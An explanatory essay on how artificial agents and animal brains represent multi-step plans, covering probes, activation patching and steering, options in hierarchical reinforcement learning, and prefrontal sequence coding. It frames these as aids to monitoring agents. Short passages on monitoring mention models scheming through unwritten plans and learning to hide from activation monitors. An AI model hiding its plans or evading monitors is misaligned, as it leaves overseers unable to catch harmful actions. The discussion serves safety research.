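# How agents represent plans at several time horizons, and what this means for monitoring them

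## What counts as a plan, and how one is found inside a network

An artificial agent is a computer program that acts, observes the result and acts again until it finishes a task. Many agents now run on large language models, and people give them tasks that take dozens or hundreds of steps, such as repairing software or collecting figures from several websites. On such tasks an agent may hold a plan, meaning a represented sequence of future actions or subgoals that influences what the agent does now. It may also hold several plans at once, such as a detailed one for the next few steps and a rough one for the whole task, and change the detailed one far more often. Interpretability researchers, who study the computations inside neural networks, try to find where a network stores such plans and how far ahead they reach. This matters for AI safety because an overseer who could read a plan early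 might prevent a harmful action.

Aghzal, Geva and colleagues, in *Toward Mechanistic Interpretability of LLM Agents*, describe a web agent asked to use espn.com to find Cristiano Ronaldo's statistics for Portugal in every World Cup. Its next action is to type a query into a search engine. Its current subgoal (an intermediate state on the way to the final goal) is to reach a page with his statistics. A sensible overall plan would be to open ESPN, find the player, restrict the figures to the national team and collect the tournaments one by one. The next action changes at every step and the subgoal every few steps, while the overall plan might last the whole task. The agent searches for "Cristiano Ronaldo Portugal statistics", clicks on his name and lands on Wikipedia. Both actions are well formed, but the agent is now on the wrong website. The two actions alone don't show whether it had a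 bad overall plan or had none and took the next plausible step each time.

### Policy, reward and value

Much of the vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns by trial and error which actions bring reward. Sutton and Barto's *Reinforcement Learning* (2018) is its standard textbook. In each state, the agent takes an action, then receives a new state and a number called the reward. Its policy is the rule that turns states into actions, or into probabilities of actions. A language-model agent chooses actions based on its latest observation and a memory of what came before. That memory is mostly the text in its context, which includes the task, the pages it has opened, and its own earlier output.

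For a concrete reward scheme, take the puzzle game Sokoban, in which an agent pushes four boxes onto four targets. Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent on it with a reward of −0.01 for every step, +1 for each box pushed onto a target, −1 for pushing one off again, and +10 for getting all four in place. What the agent learns to maximise is the discounted sum of everything still to come,

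$$G_t = r_{t+1} + \gamma r_{t+2} + \gamma^2 r_{t+3} + \dots$$

where the discount factor $\gamma$ (0.97 in their training) shrinks each reward a little more for every step of delay. At that rate a bonus of 10 counts for about 5.4 if it is 20 steps away and for about 0.5 if it is 100 steps away. The value of a state is the discounted sum that the agent can expect from there under its policy.

Discounting therefore sets a kind of horizon, but only for how much rewards count, and an agent can value distant rewards without representing any future action. Suppose that turning left at some junction has led to the exit many times in training. The agent learns a high value for turning left there, so it turns left. It can do this without representing the corridor beyond. Far-sighted behaviour is thus weak evidence of a plan, which is why researchers look inside the network.

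### Definitions that ask for different things

Bush and colleagues count any sequence of potential future actions as a plan. On their account, an agent plans if it forms such sequences, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and is influenced by them when it acts. This definition is close to older ones. Classical AI treated planning as a search for actions that lead from the present state to a goal state, and neuroscientists have defined it as selecting actions by the desirability of their outcomes. Reinforcement learning researchers have usually also required the agent to consult an explicit world model, a component that predicts what each action will do. Bush and colleagues dropped this requirement because the agent they studied has no such component. They require only that the agent predict consequences in some way.

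Evaluation is probably the hardest of Bush and colleagues' conditions to check. A researcher can try to read a future action out of a network, and can tamper with the network to see what changes, but evaluation leaves no such obvious trace. Bush and colleagues look for it indirectly, in cases where the agent avoids a bad plan or improves on one.

Work on language models instead emphasizes what an internal representation causes. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, use the example "Someone who handles financial records is", which should continue with "an accountant". To count this as planning, they require an internal representation of "accountant" that causes the model both to write that word later (forward planning) and to write "an" rather than "a" before it (backward planning). They set this strict requirement because a model's outputs can be predictable without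 planning. If a model is printing 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on, anyone with access to its internals could predict many of its future outputs, but the task requires no planning.

Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, distinguish planning from improvising in a similar way. A writer of rhyming couplets can compose the second line word by word and look for a rhyme only at the end, or pick the rhyme first and build the line towards it, and both methods might produce the same line. They define a model as planning if it has an internal representation that points to a later word, and suppressing that representation removes the later word from the output and also changes the next word and at least one word in between.

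Neither of these definitions mentions evaluation. A model that picks the first rhyme it finds and steers the line towards it, without comparing it to other rhymes, could pass Nainani and colleagues' test but fail Bush and colleagues' test. So two papers that report planning may be reporting different things.

### What the word "planning" runs together

An agent's plans can vary independently in horizon, level of detail and number. Horizon is the number of steps ahead that a plan reaches, and it needs a unit, because six words ahead in a line of verse is hardly the same distance as six clicks ahead on a website. "Collect the figures from ESPN" covers the web agent's whole task but leaves almost every click open, whereas a more detailed plan for only the next three clicks might specify each button. Reinforcement learning formalizes the levels in between with options, which are actions that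 last many steps. An agent may also hold several rival plans, and someone who reads only one of them may forecast the agent's behavior wrongly.

An agent can write its plan down, in a to-do list or in its chain of thought, the reasoning text that a language model produces before its answer or action. Or the plan may exist only as a pattern of numbers inside the network. An agent can also have both a written plan and an internal one, and the two may differ.

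An agent may fix a plan at the start and carry it out, or revise it as it goes. Changing a stored plan before carrying it out is called replanning. At the extreme, an agent works everything out afresh at each step. Its behaviour could still look consistent, because similar situations keep leading it to the same answer, but there would be no lasting plan to find.

### Layers, activations and the residual stream

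A neural network is a stack of layers. Each layer takes in a list of numbers, transforms it and passes the result on. The numbers that a particular input produces are the network's activations. The weights are numbers learned during training, and they stay the same from one input to the next.

Most language models are transformers, which process text as tokens (words or pieces of words) and keep a running vector for each token, the residual stream. Every layer reads from this vector and adds to it. In the notation of Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, with some bookkeeping left out,

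$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \text{Attn}_\ell + \text{MLP}_\ell$$

where $h_\ell$ is the stream after layer $\ell$, the attention term brings in information from other tokens, and the MLP term transforms what is already there at this one. Because layers add to the stream, what an early layer writes tends to stay in it. As Okamoto and Sarti (2026), in *Encoded Early, Used Late*, point out, a feature written early remains readable further on even if no later layer ever makes use of it.

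A transformer starts a new residual stream for each token, so a plan can outlast one token only if attention retrieves it from earlier positions, the network recomputes it, or the agent has written it down. Recurrent networks, such as Bush and colleagues' Sokoban player, instead carry an internal state from one time step to the next.

### Reading a plan, and testing whether the network uses it

A toy agent shows the two main methods. It walks down a corridor past a lamp and reaches a junction three steps later, where it turns left if the lamp was green and right if it was red. After the agent passes the lamp, its network keeps two numbers, $a$ and $b$, both +1 for green and −1 for red. At the junction the agent turns left if $b$ is positive, and nothing in the network reads $a$.

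A probe is a small classifier that a researcher trains to read some property from activations. Here the researcher would record $a$ and $b$ on many walks, label each record with the turn that the agent later made, and fit a formula of the type

$$\hat{y} = g(Wh + c)$$

in which $h$ is the recorded activations, $W$ and $c$ are fitted numbers, and $g$ converts the result into a prediction. The weighted sum makes this a linear probe. A probe on $b$ predicts the turn three steps ahead without a single error. A probe on $a$ does just as well, although $a$ has no effect on anything. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, traced the problem to the procedure itself: the researcher trains the probe separately from the network, so the probe's success shows what information the activations contain and leaves open whether the network's own predictions depend on it.

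A probe given only the lamp as input would also score perfectly, so neither result shows that the network has computed anything beyond its input. Bush and colleagues control for this by training comparison probes on the raw observation. Barez and colleagues recommend also training the same sort of probe on random labels to see how much worse it does. If the gap is small, the probe's score may be due to its own flexibility.

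To find out what the network uses, someone has to change the activations and watch the behaviour. This is a causal intervention. In activation patching the researcher runs the network on two inputs and copies part of the activations from one run into the other. Copy $b$ from a red walk into a green walk, and the agent turns right. Copy $a$, and it still turns left. With a more complicated network the researcher usually measures a score, such as the network's preference for one answer over another, and compares it before and after:

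$$s_S(x) = M(f(x)) - M(f(x_{[S \leftarrow \tilde h]}))$$

Here $f$ is the network, $x$ the input, $S$ the part the researcher overwrites, $\tilde h$ the activations pasted in, and $M$ the score.

Steering is a similar method in which the researcher adds a chosen vector to the activations, $h + \alpha v$, and adjusts $\alpha$ to change the strength. The vector often comes from a probe's weights, or from the difference between the average activations in two sets of examples. In the corridor, a probe with access to both numbers would probably weight them equally, so steering along its direction would shift $a$ and $b$ together. The agent would change its turn, as predicted, and a careless reader would wrongly conclude that it uses both numbers. For this reason, Barez and colleagues treat successful steering as evidence of causal influence, not as an explanation of the mechanism.

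An intervention that has no effect can also mislead. If the rule were instead that the agent turns left when either number is positive, then on a green walk, flipping $a$ or $b$ alone would not change the turn, but flipping both would send the agent right. Real networks often hold the same information in several places, so finding no effect is weak evidence that the network doesn't use that information.

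A network can also use information that is hard to read, as *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) points out. Suppose the network stores the turn in whether two numbers have the same sign, and each sign alone is effectively random. A linear probe would do no better than guessing, even though the agent's behaviour depended entirely on whether the signs matched. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) recommends using probes to generate hypotheses and confirming them by other means, chiefly interventions.

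$b$ may not count as a plan. It encodes a future action and causes it, but it has no effect before the junction, because the agent walks straight ahead whatever $b$ is. If the corridor were wider, and a positive $b$ also made the agent drift towards the left-hand wall as soon as it had passed the lamp, the stored turn would shape the steps that lead up to it. Hanna and Ameisen, and also Nainani and colleagues, ask for this kind of influence. Bush and colleagues would still want the agent to evaluate the turn by its consequences, which this agent never does.

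### Why an overseer would want to see a plan

A monitor is a person or system that reads an agent's actions, text or activations in order to flag trouble. The simplest kind reads only actions, so it may catch a mistake late. Aghzal and colleagues note that an agent can make a wrong decision and then execute several steps correctly before anything visibly goes wrong. In the Ronaldo task the harm is a wasted search. In Sokoban it can be permanent, because the agent can push boxes but not pull them, and one push into a corner may make the puzzle unsolvable. Software agents can also take actions that are hard or impossible to undo, such as deleting a database or sending an email. A monitor that could read the plan could intervene during some of the steps between the wrong decision and the harm, but it would get no more steps of warning than the plan's horizon covers.

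If an agent writes its plan down, a monitor can read it. Hanna and Ameisen worry that unwritten plans might let a model scheme, that is, pursue a hidden aim while appearing to cooperate, without alerting anyone who reads only what it writes. The obvious response is to monitor the model's activations, but Barez and colleagues list the difficulties: somebody has to choose which of millions of internal features to watch, legitimate reasoning can look suspicious, and a model monitored this way may learn to hide.

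They also hold that a probe can be good enough for detection even when nobody has shown that the network uses what the probe reads, since an alarm only has to go off at the right times. That is true as long as the probe's reading stays correlated with what the agent does. In the original corridor, a monitor that reads $a$ predicts the turn correctly until further training, or an unusual input, changes $b$ but not $a$. It then predicts a left turn while the agent goes right. A monitor that reads $b$ can't fail this way, but its reading will be out of date if the agent replans before it reaches the junction.

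## Options in reinforcement learning: actions that last many steps

In the corridor example, a researcher had to search a network for the number that stored the coming turn. Some reinforcement learning agents are designed to store such information in a known place. *Between MDPs and semi-MDPs* (Sutton, Precup and Singh, 1999) introduced options, which are courses of action that last many steps and that an agent can choose in the same way as a single action. While an option runs, the program records which one it is, so a monitor can read it without a probe. The record is useful only if whoever reads it knows what the option does, which is much harder to find out when the agent has learned its options from reward.

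### Four rooms and eight hallway options

Sutton and colleagues' main example is a small grid in which walls separate four rooms and a single hallway cell connects each room to each of its two neighbours. The agent can try to move up, down, left or right. It moves as intended with probability 2/3 and otherwise goes in one of the other three directions. If a wall is in the way, the agent stays where it is.

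An option has three parts. The initiation set $\mathcal{I}$ contains the states in which the agent may start the option. The internal policy $\pi$ gives the probability of each action in each state while the option runs. The termination condition $\beta$ gives, for each state, the probability that the option ends there. Sutton and colleagues wrote two options for each room, one per exit. For example, the option for leaving by the east hallway can start anywhere in the room and follows the shortest path to that hallway. Its $\beta$ is 0 inside the room and 1 outside it, including in the hallways. A single action also counts as an option that always ends after one step, so an agent can choose among long and short options.

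A higher-level policy $\mu$ chooses an option, the agent follows it until it ends, and $\mu$ chooses again. While an option is running, the agent's actions depend on it as well as on the state. For example, options for picking up and putting down an object may require different movements from the same position. The label of the current option is therefore stored information about where the agent is heading, and it influences every action until the option ends. If someone overwrote "east hallway" with "south hallway", the agent would change course. This influence follows from the way the program works, whereas in the corridor example it took an intervention to establish it.

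The label covers only the current option, though. Since $\mu$ chooses the next option only when the current one ends, an agent can cross three rooms without storing the route. An observer who knew $\mu$ could work out the likely sequence of rooms, but couldn't read it directly from the agent.

### How option models speed up planning

In reinforcement learning, planning usually means using a model of the environment to compute values, and from them a policy. To plan with options, an agent needs to predict what each option will do. Sutton and colleagues use two quantities for an option $o$ that starts in state $s$ and ends after $k$ steps, where $k$ may be random:

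$$r_s^o = \mathbb{E}\left[r_{t+1} + \gamma r_{t+2} + \dots + \gamma^{k-1} r_{t+k}\right]$$

$$p_{ss'}^o = \sum_{k=1}^{\infty} \gamma^k \, P(s', k)$$

An option's model has two parts. The first is the discounted reward that the agent can expect while the option runs. The second is a weight for each state $s'$ in which the option could end. This weight is the probability $P(s',k)$ that the option ends in $s'$ after exactly $k$ steps, multiplied by $\gamma^k$ and summed over every possible $k$, so later endings count for less.

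An option might walk down a ten-step corridor without slipping, with no reward on the way and a discount factor of 0.9, as in the four-rooms experiments. Because it always reaches the far end in ten steps, its arrival weight is $0.9^{10}$, or about 0.35. Its expected reward is 0, but would be about −6.5 if each step gave a reward of −1. If the agent slipped on half of its walks and took 14 steps in total on those, the arrival weight would fall to about 0.29.

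The agent computes values by starting with a guess $V_0$ and repeatedly updating every state:

$$V_{n+1}(s) = \max_{o} \left[ r_s^o + \sum_{s'} p_{ss'}^o V_n(s') \right]$$

Suppose the far end of the corridor is worth 1 and every other cell starts at 0. With single actions, the first round of updates gives the neighbouring cell a value of 0.9, the second gives the next cell 0.81, and the near end reaches 0.35 only in the tenth round. With the corridor option, the near end reaches 0.35 in the first round.

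The same thing happened in the four-rooms grid when the goal was in a hallway. After two rounds with single actions, most cells still had a value of zero. With the hallway options, one round gave accurate values throughout the rooms next to the goal, and a second round covered the whole grid and produced an optimal policy. Each round also took less computation, because the agent compared two hallway options in each cell instead of four actions.

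Sutton and colleagues acknowledge that this was a favourable case. When they moved the goal to the middle of a room, the hallway options alone could never complete the task, since none of them ends there. After they added the single actions, accurate values spread cell by cell for two rounds until they reached a hallway, then room by room. By the fourth round the values were nearly right everywhere. They also cite work in which extra options slowed planning because the initial values were too optimistic.

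Arrival weights merge likelihood and delay, which is a drawback for an observer. A weight of 0.35 can mean certain arrival in ten steps or a 39% chance of arrival on the next step. A monitor should probably respond differently to those two forecasts, so it would need the separate probabilities $P(s',k)$.

### Replanning by interrupting an option

An agent that always finishes what it starts may follow an option long after it has become a poor choice. The agent can avoid this with values it already has. Let $Q^\mu(s,o)$ be the value of continuing with option $o$ from state $s$ until it ends and following $\mu$ from then on, and let $V^\mu(s)$ be the value of choosing afresh with $\mu$ straight away. Sutton and colleagues' rule is to interrupt the option whenever

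$$Q^\mu(s,o) < V^\mu(s)$$

Suppose the agent is 8 steps from a goal worth 1 on its current route when a door opens beside it, and the route through the door takes 3 steps. Ignoring slips, continuing is worth $0.9^8$, or about 0.43, and switching is worth $0.9^3$, or about 0.73, so the agent drops the option. An agent whose values assumed the door was still closed would stay on the old route.

Sutton and colleagues prove that, from any starting state, an agent that follows this rule can expect at least as much reward as one that finishes every option. Suppose one agent never interrupts, and another interrupts at the first opportunity but finishes every option after that. The two behave identically up to the interruption. From there the interrupting agent can expect $V^\mu(s)$, whereas the other can expect only $Q^\mu(s,o)$, which is smaller. So a single interruption can't lower the expected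 reward. By the same argument, an agent that interrupts twice does at least as well as one that interrupts once, and so on up to the agent that interrupts at every opportunity. If there is any chance that an interruption will occur, that agent's expected reward is strictly higher than that of the agent that never interrupts.

The guarantee is only that an agent that interrupts its options will do at least as well as one that completes them, so it may still fall short of the best possible behaviour. In one navigation task, Sutton and colleagues provided seven landmarks and an option for travelling to each. The best route from landmark to landmark took 600 steps. With interruption, the agent turned towards the next landmark before reaching the current one, which shortened the trip to 474 steps. The best possible route took 425 steps.

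Interruption also makes the current option a worse guide to the future. The corner-cutting agent's option may be "heading for landmark 4", but the agent turns off before it gets there. In another example, the agent must move a mass from position 0 to position 2, using one option that brings it to rest at 1 and another that brings it to rest at 2. This takes more than 200 steps without interruption and 121 with it, because the interrupting agent never has to bring the mass to rest at 1. A monitor could partly allow for interruptions by reading the values as well as the option's label, since the gap between $Q^\mu(s,o)$ and $V^\mu(s)$ shows how close the agent is to switching.

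In the extreme case, an agent reconsiders at every step and follows whichever option currently has the highest value, so no option need last longer than one step. Sutton and colleagues point out that the options would still be useful, because they speed up the computation of the values. But an option's label would no longer indicate that the agent is committed to following it.

### Learning options from reward

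People designed the hallway options, but Sutton and colleagues also showed that an agent can learn an option's internal policy if someone supplies the subgoal. They gave a value of 1 to ending in the target hallway and 0 to ending anywhere else outside the room, and the agent learned the way to the hallway by ordinary reinforcement learning. They didn't address where subgoals should come from.

Bacon, Harb and Precup (2016), in *The Option-Critic Architecture*, did without subgoals. In their method, option-critic, the designer only has to choose the number of options. The agent learns the internal policies and termination conditions together, by making small changes to both in whichever direction raises the expected reward. For the termination condition the update is

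$$\vartheta \leftarrow \vartheta - \alpha \, \frac{\partial \beta_o(s)}{\partial \vartheta} \left( Q(s,o) - V(s) \right)$$

where $\vartheta$ stands for the parameters of the termination condition and $\alpha$ for the size of the change. The bracket contains the same comparison as the interruption rule. If continuing with the option is worth less than choosing afresh, the bracket is negative and the update makes the option more likely to end in that state. If continuing is worth more, the option becomes less likely to end there. Option-critic in effect builds the interruption rule into the options themselves, a little at a time.

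Bacon and colleagues tested the method in the four-rooms grid. They kept the goal in the east doorway for 1,000 episodes and then moved it to a random cell in the lower right room. Over 350 runs, the option-critic agents recovered from the move faster on average than agents without options. With four or eight options, the agents were more likely to end an option near a doorway than elsewhere, roughly where people had placed the endings in 1999. This looked like a success for interpretability as well as for learning, because nobody had given the agents information about doorways.

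### Why learned options collapse

Options that an agent learns this way often degenerate. Bacon and colleagues noticed that they get shorter during training. Harb, Bacon and colleagues (2017), in *When Waiting is not an Option*, trained option-critic agents on Atari games and saw the termination probability climb quickly to 100%, so every option lasted a single step.

One reason is that single actions are enough to solve any task of this kind, so the reward alone gives the agent no reason to stay with an option. The update is also biased toward termination. In many implementations, $V(s)$ is the value of the best available option, so the current option's value can equal it but never exceed it. Liu and Jing (2026), in *When Do Options Help?*, point out that the update can then raise the termination probability but never lower it. Suppose two options are each worth 0.50 in some state, but the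 agent's estimates vary between 0.48 and 0.52. Each time the current option has the lower estimate, the agent makes it more likely to end there, and no later update reverses the change. Harutyunyan, Dabney and colleagues (2019), in *The Termination Critic*, also attribute part of the collapse to noise in the value estimates.

The opposite failure is a single option that never ends. *Temporally Extended Mixture-of-Experts Models* (2026) describes how this can happen when $V(s)$ is an average over the options that the agent might pick next. The best option is then worth more than the average, so the update makes it last longer. In *Diversity-Enriched Option-Critic* (2020), the termination rule tends to suppress weaker options before the agent has explored them properly, often leaving one option to handle the whole task. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning in Multi-Goal Spatial Navigation with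 Autonomous Mobile Robots* (2025) notes that both failures turn the agent back into an ordinary one without options.

Harb and colleagues tried to prevent the shrinking by penalizing the agent by a small amount $\eta$ for each switch. This adds $\eta$ to the bracket in the update, so a new option has to beat the current one by a margin. In Amidar, a game in which the player travels along a grid of paths, options lasted for long stretches and ended at intersections, where the agent had a choice to make. One setting of the penalty raised the final score from 512 to 880. The best penalty differed between games, and in Breakout the agent scored lower with a penalty only slightly above the best one than with no penalty. Harutyunyan and colleagues found in four rooms that even with a switching penalty, the termination probability tended to settle at 0 everywhere or 1 everywhere.

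The number of tasks also affects which options an agent learns. If the objective penalizes switching and there is only one task, a single option that does everything scores best, as *Toward Discovering Options that Achieve Faster Planning* (2022) points out. With more tasks than options, the agent does better by learning segments that several tasks share, such as the way out of a room. To avoid ending up with one option that does everything, *Reusable Options through Gradient-based Meta Learning* (2022) trains a small number of options on a larger number of tasks.

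Harutyunyan and colleagues went further and stopped using the reward to train terminations. Their agent learns its internal policies from reward as usual, but adjusts each termination condition to minimise

$$H(X_f \mid o)$$

the entropy of the option's final state $X_f$, which is low when the option nearly always ends in the same place. In four rooms, with a goal that moved between eight locations, this produced options that ended in small, distinct regions. That is useful to an observer, who can learn where an option ends and expect it to end there again. It doesn't guarantee that the place is meaningful, because the entropy is equally low whichever single state the option ends in. In practice the method favoured states that the agent visited often.

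### Are options easier to interpret?

At every step, an options agent exposes the label of its current option and whether it has just switched. An observer who also knows the option's internal policy and termination condition can forecast where the option will end and roughly when. An option with a 10% chance of ending at each step lasts ten steps on average, so its label can give several steps of warning. If the options collapse into single steps, the label helps predict little beyond the next action. If one option never ends, its label never changes, so the observer learns nothing new by reading it.

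*Discovering Temporal Structure*, a survey of hierarchical reinforcement learning by Klissarov, Bagaria and colleagues (2025), lists interpretability among the field's potential benefits. People would find it easier to follow a robot's decisions as "reach the stairs" and "descend to the first floor" than as forces on its joints, and they could correct the robot in the same terms. Klissarov and colleagues add that not all hierarchical methods produce interpretable behaviour. Harb and colleagues argue that longer options are easier to understand because they compress information, so the agent can communicate which option it is following and leave out the details.

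I think a lot of the appeal of the stairs example comes from the names.

 

Descriptive names for options come from people. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) describes a system in which a person divided the task "stack blue block" into finding the block, getting it and putting it in place, so the agent learned skills people already understood. Option-critic's options have only numbers. "Option 3" summarises the agent's behaviour only for someone who knows what option 3 does, and learning that requires studying the option in many states.

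Some learned options are easy to interpret. When Bacon and colleagues gave an agent two options in the submarine game Seaquest, one specialised in moving up and the other in moving down. *Iterative Option Discovery for Planning, by Planning* (2023) reports that one option in a maze task with buttons had a strong tendency to move upwards, but describes the learned options in general as "not very interpretable". The options still differed from one another and seemed to be strongly associated with which button the agent reached. Knowing which option the agent is using could therefore help a monitor forecast its behaviour, even if nobody could describe the option's purpose. *LISA* (2022) also warns that learned options may not match any concrete skill, and ties its own skills to language.

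Liu and Jing give the most detailed reason to doubt that an improvement from adding options shows an agent has learned useful long-lasting skills. In a version of the four-rooms task where each step carried a penalty of 1, they increased the number of options from one to eight, and the expected number of steps to the goal fell from about 963 to 117. When they forced every option to end after a single step, the number still fell from about 963 to 122, so nearly all of the improvement occurred without any option lasting longer than one action.

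Liu and Jing then checked, cell by cell, whether each option's preferred action led closer to the goal. In a version of the grid where the agent sometimes jumped to a random cell, a typical option's preferred action was wrong in about 59% of cells, whether the agent had one option or eight. But the share of cells in which every option was wrong fell from 59% with one option to 4% with eight, so the options were serving as backups for one another. The individual options were so often wrong because their internal policies hardly explored, and each tended to settle on the first action that looked good. When Liu and Jing made the agent take a random action 10% of the time during training, a single option reached the goal in about 37 steps.

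Those eight options did not correspond to skills that an observer could have named. The doorway endings that Bacon and colleagues found are therefore weaker evidence, since a pattern can match human intuition and still contribute little to the agent's success. However, Liu and Jing's main results come from a grid with 104 free cells, and their neural-network experiments showed no consistent effect of learned termination in either direction. Their argument also covers only terminations learned from reward, so it leaves open whether switching costs or predictable endings can produce options worth naming.

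A monitor's designer could measure how much the option label helps by comparing forecasts of the agent's position ten steps later with and without it. The label should help a great deal with the hand-written hallway options, because an agent in the middle of a room could be heading for either exit. It should add almost nothing if the agent's options all end after one step.

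## The prefrontal cortex: storing several future steps at the same time

An agent that follows Sutton and colleagues' hallway options stores the label of its current option but nothing about later ones. Monkeys and mice seem to store more. In recordings from their prefrontal cortex, a region at the front of the brain that is crucial for planning, separate patterns of activity represent the first, second and third steps of an upcoming sequence at the same time. Someone who knew which pattern belonged to which step could read the whole sequence before the animal moved.

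### Monkeys preparing cursor and eye movements

Hajime Mushiake and colleagues at Tohoku University trained monkeys to steer a cursor through an on-screen maze with joysticks, with pauses between steps. They recorded neurons in the lateral prefrontal cortex while each monkey prepared its moves. According to Medical Xpress's *The Brain's Executive Is An 'Event Planner'* (2006), the neurons' activity reflected every cursor movement the monkey had to prepare, but only 9% of the neurons reflected the coming arm movements. An observer could have learned from these neurons where the cursor was going, but little about how the arm would move it there.

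Single neurons responded to a particular movement at a particular place in the sequence. *Inferential planning in the frontal cortex* (Donnarumma, Parr and colleagues, 2026) describes one neuron that responded to "right" as the first movement, another that responded to "left" as the second, and another that responded to "left" as the third. Because different neurons represented "left" at each step, the brain could store it twice without confusing the two steps.

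In *Geometry of sequence working memory in macaque prefrontal cortex*, Xie, Hu and colleagues (2022) studied this kind of code in a much larger population of neurons. Two macaques watched two or three targets appear one after another, each at one of six positions on a ring. After a delay of 2.5 to 4 seconds, they had to look at the same positions in the same order. During the task, the researchers used a microscope and a fluorescent marker of neural activity to record 5,325 neurons in the lateral prefrontal cortex.

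Targets never repeated within a trial, so there were 120 possible sequences of three. The brain could have used a separate pattern for each of them. Instead, the activity late in the delay was close to a sum with one term per target:

$$h \approx \lambda_1 U_1 q_1 + \lambda_2 U_2 q_2 + \lambda_3 U_3 q_3$$

Here $h$ is the joint activity of the neurons, and $q_1$ is a pair of numbers that gives the first target's position on the ring. $U_1$ places that pair in a plane within the space of all possible activity patterns, and $\lambda_1$ sets its strength. The other two targets use the same ring layout, each in its own plane. The three planes were nearly orthogonal (at right angles to one another), so changing the second target hardly affects what an observer reads from the first plane.

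Each plane is an activation slot, a part of the neurons' joint activity reserved for one step of a sequence. About a third of the neurons contributed to each slot, and some contributed to several, so the slots did not correspond to separate groups of cells.

The monkeys' mistakes fitted this geometry. Planes for neighbouring steps overlapped more than planes for distant ones, and when monkeys recalled a target at the wrong point in the sequence, they usually swapped it with a neighbour. The ring was smaller for later targets and almost disappeared on error trials. *Oscillatory control over representational geometry of sequence working memory* (Fang, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) links rhythmic activity in frontal cortex to the process that binds each new item to its slot. This process was also disrupted when monkeys made errors.

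Xie and colleagues trained probes to read the target at each step. Probes trained on some sequences also worked on others, and those trained on two-target sequences worked on three-target ones. However, probes trained on the delay period did not work while the monkey was reproducing the sequence. A monitor that relied on a delay-period probe would have been unable to read the plan as soon as the monkey began to act.

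Remembering three dots may not be planning, since the same activity could be a record of what the monkey saw. A related experiment that Donnarumma and colleagues discuss helps distinguish memory from intention. Monkeys saw two targets, and then a cue indicated whether to look at them in the order shown or in reverse. The slot for the first target on forward trials matched the slot for the second target on backward trials, and in both cases this was the target the monkey was going to look at first. The slots therefore followed the order of the coming actions.

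Before the cue, the monkeys' neural activity favoured the forward order, and a backward cue reversed it, which is a small case of replanning. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2024, *Flexible control of sequence working memory in the macaque frontal cortex*) also had monkeys sort remembered sequences, and found that activity in the subspaces predicted what the animals did on single trials.

### Mice tracking progress through a loop of goals

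Monkeys in these experiments had only two or three steps to store, and a screen showed them the steps. In *A cellular basis for mapping behavioural structure*, El-Gaby, Harris and colleagues (2024) gave mice a longer sequence that the mice had to discover. Thirteen mice explored a grid of nine platforms, four of which supplied water in the fixed order a, b, c, d and then a again. New tasks moved the rewards to different platforms but kept the loop. Experienced mice often went straight from d back to a on the first trial of a new task, although they had never made that trip in that task.

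El-Gaby and colleagues recorded from the medial frontal cortex of seven of the mice. About 74% of the neurons responded to progress towards the next reward. One neuron might fire shortly before the mouse reached a reward, however long the trip was and whichever platform it led to. The activity stretched or compressed to fit the distance. These neurons' horizon would therefore be better measured as a fraction of the way to a goal than in seconds or steps.

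Some of these neurons also fired at a fixed lag after a particular step in the mouse's route. For example, one neuron could fire at the next reward after the mouse drank at platform 1, wherever that reward was. Others would fire at the second or third reward after platform 1. Activity would pass through this whole group of neurons and return to its starting point just as the mouse was due back at platform 1. El-Gaby and colleagues found evidence for many such groups, including groups tied to places between rewards. Together, these groups could store the route as well as the four goals.

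In a loop, "platform 1 was one reward ago" and "platform 1 comes up in three rewards" describe the same moment, so a neuron that encodes one also encodes the other. To separate memory from prediction, El-Gaby and colleagues looked for trials on which a neuron was more active than usual at its own point in the loop, and controlled statistically for the mouse's choices on the previous ten trials. Higher activity predicted that the mouse would visit the associated place, up to tens of seconds ahead. The same neurons' activity at other times did not predict more visits.

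These effects were reliable but modest. When El-Gaby and colleagues used a neuron's behaviour in earlier tasks to predict its alignment in a new one, 39% of neurons matched the prediction, compared with 25% by chance. A monitor would have to combine the activity of many neurons to get a dependable forecast.

The prefrontal cortex sometimes represents a route as a sequence rather than all at once. Tang, Shin and Jadhav (2021), in *Multiple time-scales of decision-making in the hippocampus and prefrontal cortex*, recorded from nine rats that had to alternate between the left and right arms of a maze. As a rat ran, its prefrontal neurons fired in a slow sequence lasting about eight seconds. This slow sequence contained fast sequences of 100 to 200 milliseconds that swept through positions behind, at and ahead of the rat. The fast prefrontal sequences predicted the rat's coming choice, whereas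 those in the hippocampus, a region central to memory and navigation, also represented the alternative. A single snapshot of this activity would miss most of the sweep.

*Formation of task representations and replay in mouse medial prefrontal cortex* could not confirm that task sequences support planning, because its recordings contained none while mice sampled the odour at the start of a trial. The recording method may have been too insensitive to pick up a weak signal.

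### Gates, slots and hierarchies

There are several models of how the prefrontal cortex keeps more than one item in mind. Randall O'Reilly and Michael Frank proposed in 2006 that it works as a set of stores with gates. The basal ganglia, a group of structures deep in the brain, learn when to open each gate. A store keeps its contents while its gate is closed and takes in something new when the gate opens. An animal could therefore keep a subgoal in one store while repeatedly replacing the next move in another. The stores have no built-in order, so an observer would have to find out what each one contained.

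A slot model stores the order of the steps along with the steps themselves. *A tale of two algorithms* (Whittington, Dorrell et al., 2025) describes prefrontal working memory as a set of controllable slots in neural activity, and contrasts this with hippocampal memories, which are stored in the connections between neurons. Activity can change far faster than connections can, so it suits a sequence that an animal needs for only a few seconds.

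A network can learn to remember sequences without fixed slots, though. Wang, Fusi and Stachenfeld (2025), in *Brain-like Slot Representation for Sequence Working Memory in Recurrent Neural Networks*, trained standard recurrent networks on such a task. Some networks used fixed slots, as the monkeys did, and others stored each item in a subspace that changed over time. The fixed-slot networks could reuse their slots for sequences of new lengths. A probe would be much easier to build for them, because each item would stay in the same place throughout.

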